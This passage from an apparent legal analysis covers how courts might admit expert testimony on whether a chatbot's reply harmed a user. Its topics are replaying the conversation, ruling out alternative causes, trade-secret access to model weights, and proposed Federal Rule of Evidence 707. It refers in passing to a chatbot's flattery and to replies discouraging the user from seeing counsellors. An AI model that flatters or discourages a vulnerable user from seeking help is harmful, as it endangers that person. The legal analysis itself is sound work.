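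Under the committee notes to Rule 702, an expert may teach the jury general principles without applying them to the case, as long as the principles are reliable and relevant. A researcher could explain how drift happens and leave the lawyers to argue about whether it happened in this conversation. This testimony is easier to admit but much less useful to a family that has to prove specific causation.

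Some courts have admitted group evidence with a warning. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's score for an offender's risk of committing another crime. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), the court required each report to state that the scores came from group data and that nobody had validated them on Wisconsin's population. The paper argues that this warning was inadequate, because a defendant who sees only the inputs and the score cannot tell whether these limitations affected that particular score. A jury that heard only a chatbot's average flattery score would face the same difficulty.

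Replay reduces the problem because every run uses the user's own conversation. The minimum in the memory example was 75 percent, so an expert could defend "more likely than not" but not "certainly".

The federal and state courts may differ most on how thoroughly an expert must rule out other causes. In Engilis, the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a doctor's opinion that the weedkiller Roundup had caused a man's cancer, because the doctor had not reliably ruled out obesity. California's Court of Appeal was more lenient in Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals (2015). The trial judge had struck an expert's testimony that a diabetes drug caused a former smoker's bladder cancer, because the expert had not excluded other causes. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the expert did not have to eliminate every other possibility. It also accepted that jurors could rely on studies showing more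 than a doubling of risk.

For R, the obvious alternative explanation is the user's request at turn 15. A federal judge would want to know how the expert dealt with it. An expert who has run the extra batches without turn 15 can answer in either court. Those batches take only a few thousand more replies, so there is little excuse for not running them.

### Letting the other side check

A developer could give its own expert full access to the old weights and then, when the family asks for the same access, object that the weights are a trade secret. Courts have disagreed about a similar problem with TrueAllele, a commercial program for analysing DNA.

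In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be given access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. Cen and colleagues describe two facts that helped the defendant. TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies that the prosecution's side relied on. Experts who audited the code of a comparable program, FST, had also found that it discarded some of the DNA data. This was not evident from the documentation, and researchers later showed that discarding the data led FST to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

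California's Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result in People v. Superior Court (Chubbs) in 2015. It refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code for a Kelly hearing because his expert already understood the method from patents and published articles. Cen and colleagues object that many possible programs fit the same description of a method, and the fault may lie in the details of the one actually used. A developer would like to rely on Chubbs to avoid disclosing its code, but the decision is unpublished, and California's rules generally prevent lawyers from citing it.

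Both were criminal cases, where the accused has constitutional rights that a family suing for damages lacks. A more relevant civil precedent is Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court (1992), in which people suing over a failed tyre wanted the formula for its rubber. The Court of Appeal held that a party seeking a trade secret must first show specifically why the secret is necessary to prove the claim, and found that these plaintiffs had not.

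The family may need the weights to show why it needs them, which Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22. To get around this, an expert could first add an invented note about counsellors to the transcript, run it on a later public version of the chatbot, and check whether the note makes discouraging replies more common. If it does, that would not prove what happened at turn 60, but it would give the judge a specific reason to allow the same test on the original version.

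Pickett also has to be adapted to neural networks. People could in principle read TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code, but nobody learns much by reading a neural network's weights. The family's expert needs to run the model, record its activations and change its context, none of which requires a copy of the weights. Cen and colleagues suggest that one form of access can often substitute for another, which lets a developer protect what it considers most sensitive. They add that access to a model is of little use to people who cannot pay for the computing power and expertise to test it. Dellefave notes that judges can seal records and issue protective orders, and that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act sets out how courts should protect such secrets.

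If the developer offers its own replay as a defence, Pickett helps the family more directly. A company should not be able to tell a jury that its chatbot passed 4,000 reruns while preventing anyone else from running it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have spent three years on AI evidence, but their main proposal, Rule 707, would have little effect on an expert in a case like this. It addresses AI output offered without an expert, and Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), which reproduces an abstract by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. According to Bellin, no existing rule squarely prevents this.

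A version of the problem could arise if a relative pasted the conversation into the chatbot, asked why it wrote R, and wanted to tell the jury its answer, that the memory feature was the cause. The relative knows nothing about how the chatbot works, so Rule 702 would not clearly apply. The rule would not affect R itself, because the family offers R as the event that did the harm, not as evidence that its contents are true.

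The latest draft would hold AI output offered without an expert witness to essentially Rule 702's standards. The party offering it would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note adds that if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown, although studies showing a low error rate may overcome this. The note also suggests asking whether anyone can reproduce the output, what records the system keeps, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access. A judge could ask these questions about a replay under the present rules.

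The proposal's progress has been slow:

- In May 2025, the advisory committee voted 8–1 to publish the rule, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.
- The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term, as Furman reports, and some thought there was no problem to solve yet.
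- On 7 May 2026, the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" but decided not to publish the new draft.
- The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needs the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by late 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

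The rule may not be urgent. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness who had searched the case law up to January 2026 reported finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Even if the committee revives the rule, it will not apply to the coordinated cases in San Francisco, where Judge Schulman would still have to use Sargon and Kelly.
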